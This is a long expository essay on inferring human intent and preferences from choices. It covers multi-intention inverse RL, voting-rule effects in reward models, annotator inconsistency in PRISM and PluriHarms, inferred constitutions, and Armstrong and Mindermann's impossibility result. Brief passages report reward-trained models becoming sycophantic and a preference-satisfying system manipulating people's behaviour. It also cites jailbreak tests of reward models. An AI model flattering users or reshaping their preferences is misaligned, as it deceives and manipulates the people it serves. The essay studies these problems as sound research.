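Giving every demonstration its own reward would always fit best, so an observer can't choose the number of groups by looking for the best fit. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) infers the number with a *Dirichlet process*. Each new demonstration has a prior probability of joining an existing group that is proportional to the group's size, and a prior probability of starting a new group that is proportional to a constant α. With α = 1 and 20 demonstrations already sorted, the next has a 1 in 21 prior chance of starting a new group. That chance rises if no existing reward explains the demonstration well. The observer still has to choose α, and a larger value tends to produce more groups.

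#### When a mixture looks like noise

If the observer fits a single reward to a mixed group, the result may describe nobody. Suppose half of a team values a metre at one minute, the other half values it at five, and no one makes mistakes. Exactly half of the team accepts a trade at any rate between these two. The best single fit is a careless person who values a metre at three minutes.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous answers to one question establish only how strongly the group leans toward one option. The table shows three ways in which 70% of labels could favor response A over response B. Even a perfect model could not distinguish between them using only these answers.

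| What produces the 70% | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with herself | Annotators who decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The gap between the first two columns of percentages measures lasting disagreement between people. The observer can calculate it only if some annotators answer the same question twice. The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent given the annotator's views, so an annotator who remembers and repeats her first answer will seem more settled than she is. Letting annotators decline to choose shows how many have no preference.

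*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that most practical learning methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much the strength of preferences varies between people, but they can if the data include pairs of judgments by the same person. The two judgments can be about different prompts, so developers could get this information just by recording who gave each label.

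### Majorities that go in a circle

A group may have no preference of its own, even when we know what each member prefers. Suppose three designers rank a fast route, a wide route and a quiet route.

| Designer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Wide | Quiet |
| 2 | Wide | Quiet | Fast |
| 3 | Quiet | Fast | Wide |

Two of the three designers prefer the fast route to the wide one, two prefer the wide route to the quiet one, and two prefer the quiet route to the fast one. Each designer is consistent, but no ranking fits the majority's choices. If the team first votes between fast and wide and then puts the winner against quiet, it picks the quiet route. If it starts with wide and quiet, it picks the fast one. The final choice is poor evidence of the team's intent because it depends mostly on whoever set the order of the votes.

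How often this happens depends on how much people have in common. If three people each rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is about 6%, and it stays below 10% however many people join. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result for general preferences in which the chance approaches one as the number of annotators grows. People who share most of their aims should produce fewer cycles than in either case.

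### The pooling method can decide the result

Even without a cycle, the group's apparent preference can depend on how the observer combines the votes. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote against either of the others by 55% to 45%. The *Borda count* instead gives each response two points for every first place and one for every second place. B wins under this rule, with an average of 1.45 points to A's 1.10 and C's 0.45, because the annotators who put A first still rank B second, while those who put B first rank A last.

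Developers who train a reward model on comparisons may not realize that they are choosing between these rules. The standard method fits the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit rule for two options. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people's preferences differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, this method ranks responses by their Borda count.

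The proof is short. At the best fit, each response *y* satisfies

average over *z* of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over *z* of P(y beats z)

where r is the learned reward, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), and *z* is a randomly chosen response to compare with *y*. The right side is the Borda count, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. In the example, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. They imply that people choose B over A 63% of the time, although only 45% do.

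In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics back to Zermelo. They note that the theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

#### Three ways to change the winner

The result can depend on responses that nobody would choose. B wins here, but A would win if annotators did not also compare them with C. Adding near-duplicates can also change the result. If the language model produced nine equally good paraphrases of A, they would all overtake B. Most of B's comparisons would then be with versions of A, which 55% of annotators prefer to B, and few would be with C, which B always beats. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

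Preparing the data differently can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win (the *Copeland rule*), which puts A first.

Annotators may also change their answers if they know how the developers will use them. If the 55% who favor A claimed to prefer C to B, the average scores would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport. The method of combining decisions can therefore make them less honest, which makes intent harder to infer.

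#### What comparisons leave out

Neither rule accounts for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. The researchers prove that no method using only comparisons can always identify the option with the highest average benefit.

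The same problem arises when one company gives its annotators different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

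Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people judged by different standards. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom of its range, one version of the method reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% instead of 68.2%. Scoring this cautiously is useful when one of the standards is safety, but it could also rule out anything that a minority dislikes.

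#### Work since the Borda result

Real reward models can't give every response its own score, which creates further problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They showed that the standard fitting method sometimes ranks one option above another that everyone prefers, even when a reward that respects everyone's preference exists.

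Other researchers treat the pooling rule as a choice for developers. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives that correspond to different voting rules and work out which fairness conditions each meets. Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't reduce the comparisons to a single score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects this approach to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a random mixture of options that no other option would beat on average. In the example with A, B and C, the rule always picks A. With the three designers, it picks each route a third of the time, which is fair to them but doesn't reveal a shared preference, since they don't have one.

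### Deciding for someone else

The appropriate rule depends partly on why developers asked these people. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own views to new cases, provide evidence about something the designers want to know, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. The evidence can be about facts, such as the correct dose of a drug, or about a community's views, such as what it finds offensive.

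| Role | Whom to ask | What disagreement means | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' views | People who judge as the designers would | Usually error | Majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually error | Majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | A real difference to record | Share holding each view |
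| Authority | A random, representative sample | A conflict to settle fairly | Whatever rule is fair |

The labels are direct evidence of the designers' intent only in the first role. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favored annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. When designers disagree with such an annotator, they can overrule her.

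In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classifies the decision to ask for these labels as evidence about the researchers' intent, even though the labels don't show what the researchers would have chosen. Coyne points out that designers may want a system to follow a community's judgment, whatever it turns out to be.

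Mixing the roles causes problems. If developers want to learn a community's standards but remove annotators who disagree with the developers, they will mostly find their own standards in the data. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own judgment. If some annotators applied each, the labels mixed three different standards.

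Coyne recommends collecting judgments about different qualities separately, with a suitable role for each. For example, the designers might decide the system's tone, but they might ask a representative group whether it should take sides on political controversies. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the question of roles again.

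### Does an organization have an intent?

Annotators who extend the designers' views may have no single view to extend, because the designers are often a whole company. Political scientists and lawyers have long debated a similar question about legislatures. In 1992, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that the US Congress is a "they", not an "it". Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, summarizes the argument. First, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, so the result may reflect the power of whoever sets the agenda. Second, even legislators who vote the same way may have different reasons, so a law has many intents behind it.

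Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, add that a group may contradict itself on purpose. They imagine two factions that need each other's votes to pass an environmental law. One insists on a clause that protects air quality without exception, and the other on a clause that allows some pollution. Neither will compromise, so they put both clauses in the law and accept the risk of how the courts will rule. Jorgensen and Shepsle argue that a single decision-maker could not be incoherent in this way.

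The same could happen in a company whose rules for the delivery robot require both that urgent deliveries never wait and that the robot never come within two metres of a patient. An observer who treated these rules as two noisy statements of one intent would infer a compromise that both sides had rejected.

Critics have challenged both the facts and the logic of Shepsle's argument. Doerfler cites the legal scholars Farber and Frickey, who maintain that Congress is far more stable than the theory predicts, although others reply that its procedures may hide the cycles. The linguist Timothy Grinsell points out that individuals can produce cycles too. If one designer judges routes by speed, distance and noise, and always picks the route that is better on two of the three, her choices can cycle just as the three designers' votes do, but we would not usually conclude that she has no intentions.

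Doerfler's own objection is that a shared intention isn't a sum of individual ones. Philosophers such as Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman ask what distinguishes two people taking a walk together from two strangers who happen to walk side by side. On the account Doerfler draws from this work, people act together only if each intends that "we" do something, each knows that the others intend it too, and they try to coordinate. Members of a group can meet these conditions even if they have different reasons for acting, and wanting the same thing isn't enough to meet them.

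A group can also have intentions that most of its members know nothing about. If a corporation's chief lawyer decides to settle a lawsuit, the corporation intends to settle, because its members have agreed to leave legal strategy to her. Doerfler argues that members of Congress have no similar agreement to treat a bill's sponsors as speaking for everyone. He therefore largely agrees with Shepsle about Congress, but his reason does not apply to every organization.

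Companies that build AI systems are usually more like the corporation than Congress. If a company puts one team in charge of a robot's reward function, and the other staff accept this, the team's decisions are better evidence of the company's intent than a poll of all employees. But if two teams have overlapping authority and no one can settle their disputes, the company may have no intent on the points where they disagree. An observer can look for past conflicts between the teams, find out who resolved them, and check whether later decisions followed the resolution.

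## What judgments collected to train language models reveal

Training a language model on human feedback can take many thousands of small judgments. Annotators read a prompt and either pick the better of two answers or give each answer a score. Developers use these judgments to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. For each pair of answers, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

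−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the annotator preferred, y₂ is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The result is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. If annotators gave scores, y₁ is the answer they scored higher. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

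Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind collecting judgments to train language models: annotators have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and combining the judgments recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Research on disagreement mostly questions the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, and argue that many judgments may not express a preference at all.

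### Conflicting scores from the same person

Their evidence comes from people who seem to contradict themselves in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, for which 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated chatbots' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Most preference datasets are unsuitable for this because the same person rarely judges the same item twice.

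Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they kept pairs of prompts at 0.9 or above in PRISM and 0.7 or above in PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. They counted two scores from one person as conflicting if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

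| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with conflicting scores | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Conflicting share for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

However, many of these pairs were not similar enough for different scores to be a contradiction. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 conflicts involved identical prompts, but only 65 of those also involved identical answers. In the other 70, someone gave different scores to different answers, which is what the dataset was meant to collect.

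The check on the similarity threshold raises another problem. Ghafouri and colleagues report that PRISM's rate of conflict barely changes between thresholds of 0.6 and 1, but at 0.9 this check covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and finds conflicts in 55% of them instead of 20%.

PRISM's design may explain the difference. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations began with one prompt and answers from up to four models. Four answers make six pairs, so these openings alone could supply about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If most of the 43,933 pairs came from these openings, the 55% mainly shows how often people preferred one model's answer to another's. The median annotator's 56% is suspiciously close to the 55%.

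The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and four meaningfully different. In one of the four, one prompt is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details it records. A 15-point gap between those two prompts may be a sensible response to a real difference.

#### The same request in different words

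The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 71% of cases, people scored the two versions within 15 points of each other, but in 17% the scores were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject of the request | Average harm score for each wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
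| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Large gaps were about equally common for the app and reactor requests. For the app, the average scores are almost the same, so the individual differences mostly cancel out across annotators, as random error would. For the reactor, however, one wording scores 15 points lower on average, and adding annotators wouldn't remove that gap.

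The reactor result may be a framing effect. One annotator scored the two versions 100 and 0. But the requests might not be quite equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, while the other is about maximizing power, and someone might reasonably find the first more dangerous.

#### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for conflicts in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They found 44 in PRISM, with gaps of 15 to 90 points, and sorted them into four categories.

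| Category | Conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

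They classified only the repeats that conflicted, so the results don't show how often people contradict themselves when they rate the same answer again. The 44 conflicts could be most of the exact repeats or a small fraction.

The categories also depend more on the content than on what the annotators did. The average gap was 36.5 points for "no real opinion" and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The researchers chose "no real opinion" when they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about the content. They put all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges in this category, largely because of how they had defined it.

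Some of the repeated ratings may have been made at the same time. After the opening, PRISM showed two answers sampled from the same model at each turn, so if the two were identical, an annotator would have rated the same text twice on one screen. Scores may also have depended on the other answers shown, since a plain greeting might look worse next to a friendlier one.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

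The most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This result doesn't use repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues instead sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance in random groups of that annotator's scores

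A low ratio means that an annotator scores prompts on the same theme alike, which isn't the same as being reliable. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 50 to every prompt about privacy, while another gives 20 to mild prompts and 80 to severe ones, whatever the theme. The first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1. Yet both might give exactly the same scores if asked again, and the second is arguably paying closer attention.

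In this example, the annotator with the lower ratio is also stricter on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in the data. The more consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward leniency among inconsistent annotators. It could also mean that the measure rates people who condemn whole topics as more consistent.

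To simulate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, not the published 18.6%. The published figure is close to 18.7%, which is the percentage for the two counts added together.

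Either way, the filter removes half of the annotators rather than just a few unreliable ones. Some verdicts would probably change even if a random half were removed, especially because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of 11 harm levels. They also treat disagreement as evidence of different values. If they are right, removing the more lenient annotators would remove a point of view.

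#### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing statistical methods for handling inconsistency, such as estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty, treat every inconsistency as a different amount of the same noise. They think developers should leave out judgments with no opinion behind them, but improve the question where its wording changed the answer. They add that noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean toward leniency.

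The point about leniency is weak, because a model can give each annotator a separate baseline. The point about different kinds of inconsistency is stronger. If every annotator sees only one wording, and only once, even an elaborate model can't separate the effect of the wording from a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that collecting better data by repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They recommend at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat.

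They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way would improve the trained model.

#### What the judgments taught a model

Kirk and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained one model on everyone's PRISM judgments together and another that also adapted to each person. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned for a blind comparison of these two models, the original model, and a model given a written description of the person. When they saw each model's first answer, they picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled judgments 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the one given a description 17.7%.

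So even without Ghafouri and colleagues' filter, the judgments contained information about what these people would like two years later. But the models had learned, in part, to write more. Every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57, and adjusting for length greatly reduced the advantage of training on pooled judgments. The trained models were also more sycophantic, meaning they flattered people and agreed with them too readily. People rated sycophantic conversations higher even when length was held constant.

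Removing inconsistent annotators wouldn't fix this. Someone who always prefers the longer or more flattering answer is perfectly consistent.

The participants' general aims seemed steadier than their judgments. When they reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. When they rated and ranked the same four conversations, their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. However, it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and a general statement can be consistent with many different judgments.

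### Turning judgments into rules

A reward model only returns numbers, so developers can't read it to find out what the annotators wanted. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues instead try to summarize the annotators' judgments as a short list of written rules. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to give feedback during training. Findeis and colleagues work in reverse, starting with the feedback and looking for the constitution that best helps a language model reproduce it.

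The input is a set of answer pairs and a record of which answer the annotator preferred in each. The method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar rules together using embeddings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model decides which answer each remaining rule favors in each pair, or whether the rule is irrelevant.
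5. The program discards rules that rarely apply or don't help, then ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong. The highest-ranked rules form the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in a set of human judgments to test whether the rules added anything to the default preferences of the language model GPT-4o. They derived rules from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the rules, compared with 27% without them. The rules made little difference on the original choices because GPT-4o already matched most of those without them.

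Later results were also modest. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three datasets with six language models. On average, the rules reproduced 64.5% of the choices that had not been used to derive them, compared with 50% for guessing. A refined version, which discards weak rules early and rewrites middling ones using examples of where they succeed and fail, reproduced 65.5%.

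A list of rules also doesn't specify what to do when the rules conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model given the whole list with a simple majority vote among the rules. The two agreed on only 73% of choices, or 78% with the refined rules. Different models also applied the same rule differently. When two models agreed that a rule applied, they gave the same answer about 73% of the time, while one model asked twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the model applying the rules rather than the rules themselves.

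#### A separate policy for each annotator

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces Annotator Policy Models, which use the texts an annotator has labeled safe or unsafe to infer the rules that annotator seems to follow. A language model first lists the words and phrases in a dataset that matter for safety, and a program merges these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". The program then marks which concepts appear in each text, usually about ten.

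The last step fits a simple model that predicts one annotator's labels from the concepts. In one version, each concept has a weight of zero or more, and a text is labeled unsafe if the weights of its concepts add up to a set threshold. In the other, the model is a list of rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present". Both versions treat a text as safe by default. Because every annotator's model uses the same concepts, the researchers can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them follows.

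The models predicted between 71% and 91% of labels correctly on one dataset and between 74% and 80% on another. These labels came from language models acting as annotators, except for the datasets' own reference labels. In another test, the researchers told one such annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred policies correctly showed that the first relied on drug-related concepts and the second on weapon-related ones.

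They also checked whether the concepts influenced the labels. They had a language model edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts responsible, then asked the annotator to label the edited versions. The new labels matched the predictions in most cases. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, although some edits just added a disclaimer.

### Is the inferred rule the one they meant?

Oesterling and colleagues then modeled 123 people who had each judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in 350 conversations. Some had labeled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. These people may have intended to apply the rule inferred from their labels, but that rule reflects a misunderstanding of the task rather than what the designers wanted.

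Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request. Experts had labeled this as safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover it. The same kind of pattern can therefore come from a misunderstanding or from a reasonable reading of vague instructions. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about, but not why.

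A rule can also predict a judgment for the wrong reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt made up partly of nonsense words. Both answers asked for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. An observer who saw only the choice might infer a rule in favor of detail. If longer answers are usually also warmer, a rule favoring detail and a rule favoring warmth will both predict most of the choices, just as Dawes's random weights often predicted as well as models of the judges.

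Findeis and colleagues accept that their method loses information and that several constitutions can explain the same data. Bell and colleagues try to reduce this ambiguity by deriving rules from the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. They combine these with rules from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. In a survey, 41 of 51 people personally preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone. Much of that preference may be due to the general statements, which the other constitution lacked. The people surveyed also weren't the original annotators, so their approval doesn't show that the rules describe how the annotators decided.

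Written reasons aren't conclusive either, because people can't always explain their own decisions accurately. A more direct test would use pairs for which the possible rules predict different choices, such as a short, warm answer and a long, dismissive one. If the annotator picks the short answer, the rule about detail is probably wrong.

### Rules that designers write down

Some designers also state their intent directly. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but OpenAI sets firm limits on it.

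This gives the values some order, which an inferred list of rules lacks. It doesn't fully solve the problem Clifford and colleagues describe, because someone still has to decide what "care" requires in a particular case. OpenAI has removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

Rules inferred from people's choices tend to cover different topics from the rules people state. Bell and colleagues counted how often themes appeared in annotators' reasons for their choices and in PRISM participants' general statements. Safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons and 10.7% of the statements, and fairness in 0.7% and 11.5%. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, but Bell and colleagues also suggest a more general explanation. If a model already avoids harmful answers, annotators rarely have one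 to reject. Their choices then reveal little about harm, just as the route designer's choices revealed nothing about noise when every route was equally noisy.

Judgments can reveal annotators' habits that no designer would write down as rules, such as rewarding flattery. When the rules inferred from judgments conflict with the designers' written rules, the annotators may have made a mistake, or the written rules may have left out a trade-off. The more likely explanation depends partly on whether the annotators were supposed to apply the designers' views or their own. The written rules, like a written reward function, are evidence of what the designers want but don't define it.

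OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report related experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model on cases similar to those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas had a broader effect, and reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains why the company wants the behavior it describes.

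This may be because a set of similar cases fits many different aims, and explaining the reasons helps to pick out the intended one. But the experiments tested how far training carries over to new situations, not whether the stated reasons matched what the designers wanted. If a company's written principles misdescribe its intent, a model that learns them well could apply the mistake more widely than one that only copies examples.

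## What no number of decisions can settle

Every method of inferring intent assumes something about how people turn what they want into decisions. The logit rule assumes that they choose better options more often, and Goldin and Reck assume that a default doesn't change what anyone prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, in general, no amount of data on behavior can replace such assumptions. Behavior depends on both a reward and a way of pursuing it, and an observer can't separate the two from behavior alone.

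They call the way of pursuing a reward a *planner*. It is a function, p, that takes a reward R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skills, biases and habits. Suppose an observer already knows the person's whole policy π and has nothing more to learn from watching her. The observer still has to find the right pair among all those for which

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, even a complete record of a designer's behavior is therefore compatible with every possible reward.

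### One policy explained three ways

Suppose the route designer makes her original three choices. One explanation is that she values an extra metre at 3.5 minutes and picks the best route. Another is that her reward has the opposite sign and she picks the route that scores worst on it. A third is that she wants nothing and follows fixed habits.

| Her choice | She maximizes 3.5 × metres − minutes | She minimizes minutes − 3.5 × metres | Her habit for this pair |
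|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min at 2 m over 8 min at 1 m | −3 is higher than −4.5 | 3 is lower than 4.5 | Take the 10-minute route |
| 10 min at 2 m over 14 min at 3 m | −3 is higher than −3.5 | 3 is lower than 3.5 | Take the 10-minute route |
| 13 min at 3 m over 10 min at 2 m | −2.5 is higher than −3 | 2.5 is lower than 3 | Take the 13-minute route |

All three explanations fit perfectly, but an AI system acting on her behalf would behave very differently under each. A system that maximizes the first reward will choose good routes. One that maximizes the second will send the robot on slow trips close to people. If she wants nothing, every route is equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, there is a reward compatible with her behavior under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

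Allowing for slips doesn't help, because the logit rule depends only on β multiplied by the value of each option. Someone with reward R and a β of 1 therefore behaves exactly like someone with reward −R and a β of −1. Researchers rule out the second person by requiring β to be positive, an assumption so natural that it is easy to overlook.

Observing a person in more environments can distinguish between rewards that happen to produce the same behavior in one place, but only if the observer knows how the person plans. If someone moves the walls of a maze, a person who maximizes R and a person who minimizes −R will change course in the same way. Behavior in a new environment can also refute any particular list of habits offered as an explanation, but the observer can always add another habit to the list.

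### Why simplicity is not enough

A long list of habits seems like a poor explanation, and scientists usually avoid such explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and a reward explain a policy, running the planner on the reward computes the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into an explanation in which the designer's reward is always zero and she does whatever the program outputs. This empty explanation is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

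Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the empty one. "Value a metre at 3.5 minutes and take the best route" is much shorter than a list of thousands of habits, but the empty explanation can use the same short rule, describing someone who calculates 3.5 × metres − minutes and takes the route with the highest number purely out of habit. Simplicity can't distinguish between R and −R either, because reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds very little code.

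The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. The problem with −R doesn't depend on this second claim.

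Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward allows the zero reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner allows one that always takes the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the empty explanations.

### What a normative assumption adds

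The same ambiguity arises in ordinary cases, not only in the far-fetched one where the designer tries to send the robot close to people and fails every time. When her software pre-selected the faster route, her choices were equally consistent with valuing an extra metre at 1.5 minutes and with valuing it at 3.5 minutes but being reluctant to change the default. An observer who varies the default can find out that it affects her choices, but not whether that effect is a mistake, since she may care about saving the effort of changing it.

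To settle this, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the reward or the planner that no one can deduce from observations. They compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about how things are never imply how they ought to be. In terms of probability, an observer who wants to know how likely a policy is under a given reward has to calculate

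P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Behavior doesn't supply P(p), the probability of each planner before the evidence, so the observer has to. Requiring β to be positive is one normative assumption, and Goldin and Reck's frame separability is another.

The logit rule has two interpretations, which give exactly the same probabilities. If the designer takes the wider route 82% of the time, the other 18% can be read as slips. But Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose the best option for themselves, based partly on things the observer can't see. On that interpretation, she had a good reason each time she took the narrower route.

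Evidence about how someone decides, not just what she decides, might help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. Her cards are almost certainly better than his, but he has been playing very confidently. Her call fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and be relying on her cards to win it, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

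If Alice were a computer program that estimated its chance of winning from the cards and called whenever that estimate was above one half, the first explanation would seem right. But this assumes that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. An observer who looked inside a human brain would face the same problem, without any variable names to help.

Judging how an AI system influences people also requires normative assumptions. An advertisement may inform someone or manipulate her, and she may buy the same product either way. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system rewarded for satisfying people's inferred preferences may do better by changing those people's behavior to fit a reward that is easier to satisfy.

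### Learning biases where the reward is known

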